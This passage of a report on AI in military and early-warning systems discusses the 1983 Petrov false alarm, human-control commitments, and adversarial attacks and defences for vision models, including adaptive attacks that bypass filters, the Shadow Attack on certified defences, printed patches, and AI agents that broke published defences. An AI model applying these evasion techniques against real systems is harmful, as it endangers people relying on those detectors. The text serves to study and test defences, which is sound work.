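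This changes which safeguards are worth having. Someone has to catch a weapon's error before the strike, but a fuel depot can survive some errors, so a good fallback there may be worth more than a person who checks every output. Missile warning is the dangerous exception among infrastructure, because a false alarm leaves only minutes for a decision, and nobody could reverse a nuclear launch or limit its effects to the people who made the mistake.

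### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the incident in detail. Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which left leaders about 15 minutes to decide. New satellites, brought into the Soviet command system that year, were meant to extend this to about 30 minutes by detecting the heat of a missile's exhaust.

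The satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, viewed American missile fields from about 32,000 kilometres up, at a very shallow angle. Soviet engineers had chosen the angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the unwanted sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana could line up. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds then reflected sunlight into the sensor, and that the system identified the bright spots as exhaust flames. They present this as a guess based on their own analysis.

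Petrov took no action. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) credits Petrov's intuition, but he also reasoned that a real American attack would be massive and that nobody would start a war with five missiles. His superiors might have reasoned differently, because the alarm came at a tense time. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior officials feared, to varying degrees, that NATO would use its autumn exercises as cover for a first strike.

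The system had no learned model, but its error has the same structure as distribution shift. The designers hadn't foreseen a particular alignment of sun, cloud and satellite, and the system was repeatedly wrong under those conditions. The five launch reports were hardly stronger evidence than one because they probably all had the same cause, even though each new report seemed to confirm the last.

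The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began to keep a backup satellite in a different orbit. The two satellites' viewing angles were so different that at least one would always be free of reflections. Engineers later also changed the hardware and software to filter out such events.

### The arithmetic of rare events

A warning system can be extremely accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. If it checks for missiles every ten seconds and wrongly reports an attack once in a million checks, it will raise about three false alarms a year, because a year contains about 3.15 million ten-second intervals.

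How much an alarm means depends on how often real attacks happen:

chance that an alarm is real = R / (R + F)

Here R is the number of real attacks the system detects per year and F is the number of false alarms per year. If a real attack came once a century and the system never missed one, R would be 0.01 and F about 3.15, so the chance that an alarm was real would be about 0.3%. An attack is more likely in a crisis, so the same alarm should be given more weight then, but a mistake would also do the most harm.

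To raise only one false alarm a century, the system could make only one error in about 315 million checks. Nobody could demonstrate this by watching it run. As a rule of thumb, testers who want to be 95% sure that an error rate is below p need about 3/p checks without an error. That means 3 million checks, or almost a year, for a rate of one in a million, and 300 years for one in 315 million. Testers can run a model on recorded data much faster, but the recordings would have to include the rare conditions that cause errors, and in 1983 nobody knew what those were. There are also no recordings of a large nuclear attack to train a model on, so engineers would have to rely on simulations and test launches.

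A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two such sensors that each err once in a million checks will err together once in a million million checks, or about once in 317,000 years if they check every ten seconds. This calculation doesn't hold if sunlight can fool both sensors, if both feed their data into one learned model, or if an opponent can deceive both at once. A backup therefore has to fail for different reasons. The Soviet choice of a second viewing angle was a good one because it removed the specific cause of error that the two satellites could have shared.

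### Commitments to keep people in nuclear decisions

On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have a broader policy of keeping people in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025, quotes both statements. It demands human control and oversight of the command and communications systems for nuclear weapons, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that ensure these systems won't start a nuclear decision on their own.

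The draft General Assembly resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that no nuclear-weapon state voted for it. Such resolutions don't bind states, but the British and French votes against it are striking because their own policy is at least as strict as most of the resolution's provisions.

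The latest commitment is wider but vaguer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which the two countries used in 2024.

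Promising that a human will make the launch decision doesn't ensure that the human gets accurate information. Many experts, including former military officials, worry that false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty or misguided launch, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A president with 15 minutes to respond to a false report of incoming missiles would have full control of the decision but could still base it on that report. The Franco-British wording comes closest to addressing this problem because it includes the actions that inform a decision. The UN resolution calls for human oversight of the whole system, but it doesn't specify how much time the person must have or whether there must be a second source of evidence that the model hasn't processed.

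## Technical defences and how far they hold

A second source of evidence helps even when an opponent has completely fooled a model. Most research on defences instead tries to prevent the model from being fooled, by training it on attacked images, cleaning its inputs or detecting altered ones. Many of these methods work well against attackers who don't know about them, but far fewer work against those who do.

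### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a program attacks the model throughout its training and corrects it on the altered images. With w for the model's weights and the other symbols as before, it solves this problem:

minimise over w the average of [the maximum over d of L(f(x + d), y)], where d changes no pixel by more than e

The part in brackets is the maximisation the attacker tries to solve, and the rest is ordinary training. Nobody can calculate the maximum exactly, so the program runs a short attack on each training image, typically 10 steps of projected gradient descent, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, each training step then takes about nine times as much computation.

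Hardening a model against attack also makes it less accurate when nobody is attacking. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into the ordinary error and the share of images that the model labels correctly but an attacker can push across the boundary to another label. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 images right and an attacker can flip 60 of those. Its error under attack is 5 + 60 = 65%. If a hardened version gets 88 right and an attacker can flip 30 of those, its error under attack falls to 12 + 30 = 42%, but its ordinary error rises from 5% to 12%. One probable reason is that a hardened model no longer relies on the useful but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described.

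*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models with ordinary models of the same design. The hardened models' accuracy on unaltered images was 4 to 14 percentage points lower on average, depending on the benchmark. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the most robust model labels 75.3% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% without an attack. The best undefended model labels 99.5% of unaltered images correctly, so the hardened model makes about 13 times as many errors on them.

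The 75.3% is only about one percentage point above Bartoldson and colleagues' record, and the newest of the 98 models in that ranking dates from 2024. Results on larger photographs are worse. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes a hardened model that correctly classifies 79.1% of ordinary images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Under attack, it classifies 53.1% correctly, even though the attacker may change each pixel by at most 4/255, half the limit used for CIFAR-10.

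The brightness of thermal images follows physical rules, which gives a defender some extra help. In *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) noticed that some classes of object, such as people and cars, usually keep the same order of brightness even when the weather changes. Their adversarial training gives more weight to images in which the model's detections break that order. The table shows the average precision of the detector YOLOv8, in per cent, on three public sets of infrared images before and after this training.

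| Image set | Ordinary images | Under attack | Blurred images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M3FD | 81.6 → 73.9 | 11.8 → 69.9 | 57.3 → 52.4 |
| FLIR-ADAS | 68.7 → 63.6 | 7.9 → 52.9 | 46.6 → 44.4 |
| KAIST | 74.9 → 67.2 | 7.2 → 56.6 | 49.6 → 51.8 |

This is a very good trade-off for anyone who expects to be attacked. However, the attack in the middle column took only 10 steps, and an attacker who used more steps would probably do better. The last column, which matters for drones, shows that training against attacks did little to improve performance on blurred images and in two cases made it slightly worse, so a model trained to resist attacks won't necessarily cope with a bad camera.

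### A guarantee with a radius

Adversarial training can produce a model that withstands the attacks tried against it, but it doesn't prove that other attacks will fail. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the label. The leading method for large images, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the model on all of them and outputs the most common label.

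Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and pB the share that get the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee: the output stays the same for every change shorter than

R = (s/2)(z(pA) − z(pB))

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so 99% of a standard normal distribution lies below z(0.99). The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, z(pA) is 2.33 and z(pB) is −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

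The proof works because altering the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. If that shift is small compared with the noise, the model receives nearly the same mixture of copies as before, so the vote can't change much.

In the 10,000-pixel image from the earlier example, changing every pixel by 0.01 makes a change of length 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.0. This is within the radius of 1.16, so the guarantee would rule out the attack that defeated the linear model. But turning two pixels from black to white is a change of length √2, or about 1.41, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Any useful patch is far outside the radius, and so is a new viewpoint, because moving the drone changes almost every pixel. The guarantee doesn't protect against decoys either, because nobody has altered the image. If the model mistakes a wooden launcher for a real one, that wrong label may itself be certified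 as stable.

An attacker can even exploit certification. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the "Shadow Attack" by Ghiasi and colleagues, which changes an image by more than the certified radius while keeping the changes hard to see. The altered image then gets its own certificate for the wrong label.

Smoothing also reduces accuracy and takes a lot of computation. The noise hides detail, and Cohen and colleagues could certify correct labels for only 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more detail. The defender also has to estimate pA by running the model repeatedly. By the rule of thumb for rare errors, about 300 noisy copies must all get the same label to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of copies would get a different one. For video at 25 frames a second, that means 7,500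 runs of the model every second. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies this slowness as the method's main weakness.

### Attackers who know the defence

Defences without a proof need to be tested against adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines these as attacks built after the defence is completely specified, with full knowledge of how it works. The attacker must still respect the agreed limits, such as the maximum change per pixel. An enemy may not know this much at first, but a defence that works only while it is secret may stop working once the enemy captures a drone that uses it.

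Many defences fail this test because they hide the gradient without removing the weakness. For example, a program might round every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the image reaches the model. A very small change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary attack makes no progress. Slightly larger changes still push pixels to the next level and fool the model as before. The attacker can find them by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence relies on randomness instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

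Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences that had recently appeared at three leading machine-learning conferences. The developers of those defences had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, but incomplete ones. Altogether, later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*. (DARPA paid for some of the research on defences and their testing through a programme called GARD.)

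Breaking a defence often takes little time. One published defence planted backdoor-like traps in a model so that an attacker's calculations would run into them and leave a recognisable trace. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that partly breaking this defence took two and a half hours from the first look at the code, and calls this "not an atypical amount of time".

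Researchers disagree about whether every defence needs such individual treatment. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated. The maintainers of RobustBench, the public ranking behind Bunzel's figures, think that a fixed set of strong attacks gives an accurate estimate for most models, provided the ranking restricts which kinds of model it admits. As a check, they also accept better attacks from outsiders. Their position is reasonable for adversarial training, which leaves the gradient intact, so the benchmark figures above are fairly trustworthy. It is much less reasonable for filters and detectors, which add steps that can hide the gradient.

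### Cleaning the image or raising an alarm

An input filter is meant to remove an attacker's changes before the model sees the image. Blurring and JPEG compression remove fine detail, including much of the pixel noise in a digital attack. They are much less useful against printed patches, because a pattern coarse enough to survive distance and the camera usually survives compression too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that simple filters are also easy to attack with BPDA because they leave most of the picture unchanged.

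A diffusion model, which generates pictures from noise, can serve as a stronger filter by redrawing the image to look natural again. BPDA works much less well against it because the redrawn image differs considerably from the input. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that such filters rarely restore the original image and mostly smooth the attacker's changes into something weaker. *Keep It Real* (2025) adds that diffusion filters need a lot of computing power, which a small drone doesn't have. Redrawing might also remove a real truck that is only a few pixels long.

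A defender can train a second model to flag suspicious images instead of repairing them. The attacker then needs a change that fools both models, and can usually calculate one by adding the second model's score to the loss. Carlini and Wagner broke ten defences in their 2017 paper "Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected", according to Carlini and colleagues.

Flagging suspicious images may be more useful in surveillance than elsewhere, because an analyst can look at the place where the strange pattern appeared, while a self-driving car can't do much with the warning. Woo and Lee suggest searching for abnormal patterns on vehicle surfaces and checking whether detections stay consistent from one video frame to the next. A truck that disappears from the detections for two seconds on an open road is suspicious regardless of how it is painted. The crew could respond with a pattern that resembles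 ordinary camouflage, but it would probably hide the truck less well.

### Removing patches, or training for them

Patch removal finds the suspicious region of an image and paints over it, then passes the rest to the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of this kind using 94 types of patch on pictures of people. Without a defence, the patches reduced average precision across 11 detectors to 31%. The best three methods raised it to about 76%. Against the most damaging patches, average precision fell to 56% with the best method, NutNet, and to 6% with a weaker one, Zmask.

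NutNet takes about 70 milliseconds per image, which is nearly fast enough for video, while PAD, which scored almost as well, takes about 30 seconds. PAD also did worse in a test with printed patches at distances of up to 9 metres, because it tended to mistake people for patches and erase them from the image. This error is dangerous in a targeting system because it removes people the system needs to detect.

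The methods also depend on training with similar patches. With one of them, SAC, the detector's average precision was 4% against a patch unlike those SAC had been trained on. It rose to 71% after Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a much wider variety of patches, which still didn't include that one. Patches that imitate natural pictures were the hardest to remove, but they were also weak attacks, since the detectors still scored more than 70% against them without any defence.

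In the adaptive tests, attackers easily bypassed SAC, while PAD held up well. Zheng and colleagues think this is because PAD uses a large, complicated model whose gradients are hard to follow. But hidden gradients also protected many defences that were later broken, and a modest effort may be enough to break PAD too.

Certified patch defences avoid this uncertainty, but the defender has to specify the number and size of the patches in advance. ObjectSeeker, one of the two that Zheng and colleagues tested, reached 69% against a single patch on the detector YOLOv3, compared with 87% for NutNet. The computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

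All of this concerns people photographed from nearby. For cars seen from above, the best recent evidence comes from Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*. They had only 780 labelled images from a camera above a side street, a shortage of data familiar to armies. Ordinary adversarial training on so few images was unstable and gave bad results. They therefore painted everything outside the cars black for part of the training, so that the detector couldn't rely on the background, and put patches of random pixels on the cars. They restored the full pictures in a later phase because a detector trained only on blacked-out scenes produced many false alarms.

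The team then attacked its detector with a roof patch computed with full knowledge of the finished detector. Average confidence that a car was present fell from 0.92 to 0.62, still above the usual threshold of 0.5. With four other defences and with plain retraining, it fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. The filters among those defences faced an easier test, because the team reused a patch computed against the unfiltered detector instead of computing a new one for each filter. When the team varied the attack on its own detector, confidence fell as low as 0.48, just below the threshold, so a skilled attacker could still hide some cars.

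The method also worked outdoors. With printed patches on car roofs, the undefended detector's confidence was 0.01, the retrained one's 0.38 and ARMOR's 0.75. However, these patches were computed without knowledge of the defence. Motion blur also lowered ARMOR's confidence in cars without a patch to 0.65, while the retrained detector's stayed at 0.95.

Thermal detectors show a similar pattern. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports an infrared patch that succeeded 86% of the time against an undefended detector and 28% after the detector was trained on such patches. A new patch computed against the hardened detector raised the rate to 37%. Another defence, which detects and repaints the damaged region, left the success rate at 66%.

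### Several models, several sensors

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, for example by majority vote. If an attack fools each of three models 20% of the time, and their failures are independent, it will fool at least two of them only about 10% of the time. But failures under attack are rarely independent, for the same reason that attacks transfer between models. An ensemble of similar models therefore mostly protects against random errors. However, an ensemble can reduce the accuracy lost through hardening. In Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison, MixedNUTS, which combines a hardened model with an ordinary one, had the smallest loss of ordinary accuracy, at 4.3 points below the best undefended model.

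Different types of sensor provide more independence, because they respond to different physical properties. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining their outputs. Suppose a crew can fool a camera 80% of the time and a thermal sensor 80% of the time, independently of each other. The table shows how often the crew would succeed under each rule.

| Rule | Hiding a real truck | Passing off a dummy as a truck |
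| --- | --- | --- |
| Report a truck if either sensor detects one | 64% | 96% |
| Report a truck only if both detect one | 96% | 64% |

Each rule makes one kind of deception harder and the other easier. An army could sensibly use the first rule to search for targets and the second before a strike, when a false target is the greater danger. It could also have a person check whenever the sensors disagree. For example, a truck-shaped object with no engine heat may be a dummy or a truck that has been parked all night.

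These numbers hold only if the sensors fail independently, and an opponent will try to make them fail together. A good camouflage net, for example, affects both. If engineers feed both images into one learned model, it may learn to rely mainly on the camera, and fooling the camera may then be enough. Engineers can avoid this problem by analysing each sensor's image separately and comparing only the conclusions, but they then lose some weak signals that only a joint model would detect.

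### Is defence catching up?

Steady gains give some reason for optimism. On CIFAR-10, larger models and more data have helped to raise record accuracy under attack from 71% to 75%. The infrared and aerial results are more impressive, because detectors that had failed almost completely usually worked once defended.

Defending a model can take far more computation than attacking it. Bartoldson and colleagues ran 10 attack steps for each of their 300 million training images, which required at least 3 billion gradient calculations, whereas an attack on the finished model took 40 per image. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that even the "toy" problem of small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade, and they expect language models to be harder still to defend. Old attacks also still work on new models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*,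 Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used a method from 2016 against six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their attempts to make the models misidentify people or overlook indecent images succeeded 22% to 100% of the time.

Attacking a defence may soon require no expert. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and program code of published defences and let them work alone. Together, the agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of simplified versions written for teaching. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. These results weaken the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, and they make an untested defence riskier to field. Defenders can also use such agents to check with little effort whether their filter works before an enemy does.

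Those who doubt these defences have the better evidence where an attacker can edit image files and retry without limit. A truck's crew can do neither, so a partial defence is more useful in the field than benchmark results suggest. If the crew must obtain a hardened detector's weights and compute a new pattern to fool it, many crews will fail.

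## Why defence agencies rate the weakness as critical, and how they test for it

Nobody has publicly measured how many crews would fool a real military system. DARPA still treats the question as urgent, and its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes the security and resilience of AI as "critical to national defense". The agency's GARD programme, announced in 2019, developed defences against deception and tools for testing them. Its SABER programme, announced in 2025, is building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does.

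### The case for calling it critical

DARPA's announcements and the Pentagon's testing rules each contain part of the reasoning. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Attacks can be cheap.
2. An attack that works on one copy of a model may work on every copy.
3. The model fails silently, and often with high confidence.
4. Fixing the weakness means retraining the model.
5. Nobody knows how exposed the systems in service are.

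If all of this is true, an enemy could cheaply disable a whole class of equipment, and its owner might not notice in time or be able to repair it quickly.

The cost of an attack depends on what the attacker already has. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) warned that attacks needed "progressively less knowledge" of the target while getting better at beating defences. Computing a pattern also takes little effort compared with training a model. But the attacker still has to obtain the weights or a good substitute, print the pattern and get it in front of the right sensor. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the announcement that opened the second programme, points out that most earlier research skips these steps. Tricks that need no computation, such as the Marines' cardboard box, are plainly cheap.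 Whether attacks with computed patterns are cheap is still an open question, and DARPA measures time and cost in SABER instead of assuming that they are low.

Drones that run the same model share its weaknesses. Suppose each of ten drones misses 5% of trucks, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all ten miss the same truck is 0.05 to the power of ten, or about one in ten trillion. But if all ten run the same model and the truck wears a pattern that defeats it, they can all miss it, in which case the extra drones don't help. Outdoors, the drones don't receive identical images, and printed patterns lose much of their effect with distance, so flying at different heights would give some protection. An army could also put different models on its drones, but attacks that fool one model often fool others, and the army would have to test and maintain every model.

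Fooling a detector is silent, unlike older kinds of interference. A jammed radio produces noise that the operator can hear, while a fooled detector produces a normal-looking screen with one box missing. Operators also can't avoid the problem by staying well within the system's limits. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that with many machine-learning methods, unacceptable performance occurs intermittently under ordinary conditions, not only at the extremes. The failure is silent only for people who see only the model's output. Someone watching the video may well notice a truck in garish paint, and a thermal camera may pick up a vehicle the detector missed. But armies use detectors because nobody has time to watch all the video, so in practice the failure is still mostly silent.

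Retraining is slower than an ordinary software fix. A programmer fixing a bug changes a few lines and tests the parts that depend on them. Retraining can change every weight, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) notes that the same training data may produce a different model each time. Testers therefore have to check everything the old model could do as well as the repair. In the meantime, a crew trying to fool the model can repaint its truck. Operators can also respond without retraining by going back to an earlier version, adding a filter, flying lower or switching the model off, and any of these may be enough for a week.

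The last claim is the best documented, but it proves the least. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, Bastian (2025) states that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "are unknown". That is a good reason to measure them, but an unknown risk may turn out to be small. DARPA's announcement calls the laboratory results a "large upper bound" on what attacks can achieve in practice, but this bound applies only to attacks that researchers have tried. For example, a better method usually fooled commercial models that AnyAttack hardly ever fooled.

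The rating "critical" fits a drone that steers itself after losing its link to its operator, or a detector that decides which images an analyst sees. It fits poorly where a person or an independent sensor checks each output before anything irreversible happens.

### Would an enemy bother?

Sceptics question why an enemy would develop mathematical attacks on a drone's AI when it could jam the drone, shoot it down, or hide under a net. They also note that researchers have shown deliberate attacks mostly in laboratories.

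DARPA concedes the first half. Its announcement says that most demonstrations gave the attacker "pristine control" of the input and unrestricted access to the model, and that this may give a misleading idea of how well attacks would work in military use. (There are civilian cases. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, says in the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, a podcast interview, that makers of malicious software fooled a commercial malware detector as early as 2017. But an attacker controls every byte of a file, so this is closer to the laboratory than to a truck in front of a drone.)

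DARPA's reply to the second half is that an enemy can combine simple and sophisticated means. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, says that nobody has fully explored "how an adversary can combine these things to cause real harm". For example, an enemy might break into a computer and steal a model's weights, use them to compute a pattern that fools the model, jam the pilot's link so that the drone has to rely on its onboard model, and then show the drone the pattern. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian adds that researchers have focused too much on the model, when the sensors, data links and training data are also vulnerable.

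The reply shows that such attacks are possible, but not that they are likely, because every extra step can fail. If the theft works 30% of the time, the pattern 50% and the jamming 80%, the whole plan works only 12% of the time, and a net would probably work more often. A stronger argument is that jamming is much less useful against a drone that can finish its mission without a pilot, so the onboard model becomes the next thing to attack.

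SABER won't completely settle the argument, because its rules exclude ordinary jamming and hacking unless they are used to make the AI fail. The exercises therefore can't show whether a jammer would have stopped the same vehicle for less money.

### GARD: tools for developers and testers

In February 2019, DARPA announced a four-year programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). It noted growing pessimism in the field, where effective defences looked harder to develop than new attacks. Most defences worked only against the specific attack they were designed for. GARD therefore aimed to develop a theory of what makes models vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and realistic tests to compare those defences.

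The plan covered still images, video and sound, with options such as infrared or depth images for later phases. It also covered poisoned training data, stickers on physical objects, and transfer attacks by opponents who know almost nothing about the model. DARPA singled out transfer attacks because they defeat any defence that relies only on hiding the model. Research teams had to use published attacks rather than develop new ones, which looks unwise in hindsight because many defences fail only against attacks designed specifically for them.

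The most lasting products are free software and data, which DARPA's *GARD* page lists:

- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) gives developers a collection of standard attacks and defences to try on their own models.
- Armory is a virtual testbed for repeatable tests of defences. Draper says it is meant for testing staff, including those who evaluate a system bought from someone else.
- APRICOT is a set of data for studying how well physical patches work against object detectors.
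- A collection from Google Research contains "test dummies", each representing a common approach to building a defence.

Draper hoped that a shared toolbox would shorten the time between a new attack and a defence against it. If everyone's software used the same interface, all users could install a new defence as soon as someone had written it. He did not expect any defence to remain perfect forever.

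GARD made less progress on theory. About a year before the programme ended, Draper said that practice was ahead of theory, and compared the field unfavourably with encryption, where the length of a key indicates how secure it is. Nobody can yet give a comparable figure for an image model, so a buyer has to judge a defence by the attacks it has survived.

In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes AI across the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* quotes him as calling the defences state of the art and warning that a sticker might make a model label a tank as a school bus. The article gives no figures for how well the defences work on military systems. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and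 nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

### SABER: attacking a vehicle and a drone

SABER examines how much damage attacks do to a complete system outdoors, a question GARD left open. DARPA plans two nine-month exercises in which a government-led red team will use tools from companies and researchers to attack equipment that other teams have already built.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
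| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Self-driving ground vehicle | Self-flying drone with rotors |
| Task | Cross terrain to a set point | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal camera, GPS, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light | Camera and perhaps a thermal camera |
| Red team's aim | Lower the vehicle's average speed | Make more missions fail |

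The vehicle should be harder to fool than the drone because it has more kinds of sensor. But it follows fairly predictable paths, so the red team can guess where to put a pattern, whereas the drone may approach from any direction.

Each exercise has four experiments, held at the end of months one, three, six and nine and lasting at least seven days each. The first uses only existing methods and gives a baseline. The red team may attack any part of the system that affects the AI. It can paint objects, interfere with sensors, break into databases, or plant images for the next round of training, though DARPA doesn't promise that the other side will use those images.

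According to the announcement, the red team will receive no passwords or model weights in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will compare white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. "Hidden-box" presumably means that the attacker can neither inspect the model nor query it. This comparison could be the programme's most useful result. Secrecy offers little protection if attacks work nearly as well without access, but if those attacks mostly fail, an army should spend more on preventing the theft of its weights.

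DARPA will rate the red team with a single score:

R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the weights a, b and c add up to one. The goal is for R to rise by 40% between the first and last experiments. Suppose the vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and the red team slows it to 15, so P is 0.75. With equal weights, and with T and C both at 0.6, R is 1.54. If the team then roughly halves its time and cost to 0.32 each, R rises to 2.16. This meets the goal, although the vehicle still drives at 15 km/h, so readers of the results need the speeds as well as the score.

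SABER doesn't develop defences, although its red team will share its findings with the defending side. It also excludes language models, so its results won't cover the ones in Maven.

In February 2026 DARPA announced a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop attack methods, and more contracts may follow, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). No results are public yet. If the 24-month schedule began with that contract, the vehicle exercise would end around March 2027 and the drone exercise around the end of that year. Much of the outcome may stay secret even then, because participants need security clearances and DARPA must approve any publication. DARPA's *SABER* page says the systems being attacked in the exercises could enter service within one to three years, so some may be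 in use before the public learns how they performed.

Other countries' public work is mostly research and advice. The research includes the Chinese tests of thermal patterns and the Dutch study of aircraft patches. Britain's advice on prompt injection is to plan for successful attacks, which makes the exact success rate less important.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers show a detector 300 trucks and it finds them all. They can then be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%, because a detector that missed 1% would find all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). One miss in 300 would raise that limit to 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%. A limit of 1% is not especially reassuring for a busy system, since a detector that examines 1,000 trucks a day could still miss ten.

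The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred frames from one video are closer to one trial than to 300. If 270 of the trucks stood in sunshine and 30 in fog, the test provides much less evidence about fog. Thirty successes in a row only limit the failure rate in fog to about 10%. SABER's experiments will face the same problem. If the drone flew ten missions a day for seven days without a failure, the limit would be about 4%, and it would apply only to that site and that week's weather.

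Testers of older weapons can learn more from a few trials because physical systems usually behave smoothly. An aircraft that flies well at 3,000 and 6,000 metres will probably fly well at 4,500. Engineers also know where to expect exceptions, for instance near the speed of sound. The Pentagon's guidebook says that no theory predicts where a learned model will have such exceptions, and that standard test designs therefore tend to make these models look more predictable than they are.

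An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions. Suppose a crew could paint its truck in a million different patterns, and the detector misses the truck in 100 of them. A tester who tries 300 patterns at random has a 97% chance of seeing no failures. The average failure rate is only 0.01%, but a crew that can compute one of those 100 patterns will use it every time, and the detector will always miss its truck. More random trials would improve the estimate of the average, but they wouldn't show what happens when someone searches for the worst case.

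The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, often with different methods. To test the worst case, a red team uses each trial's result to choose the next trial. If the detector's confidence drops when the truck has stripes, the team tries wider stripes, then stripes of another colour. One success proves that a weakness exists, but three hundred failed attempts don't establish the 1% limit, because the attempts are neither random nor independent. They show only that this team didn't find a weakness with the time and tools it had.

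Software can run such searches far faster than people can, but the tools the guidebook describes need a simulator that the military has approved for the purpose. Simulator results can mislead, as Blakely's comparison with a real plant showed. Mathematical proofs need no search, but they cover only the kinds of change the tester specifies.

### Demanding rules and a smaller test office

The Pentagon's written rules for testing are quite good. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, in force since December 2024, requires tests to cover data poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information from a model. It also requires a set of test data that developers never see, so that they can't adjust the model to pass. Some of these data must differ from the training examples, to show how the model handles new conditions. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also lists adversarial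 testing and runtime assurance, in which a simpler safety mechanism monitors the system while it operates. The manual excludes generative AI because the procedures for testing it weren't mature, but Maven gained language models at about the same time.

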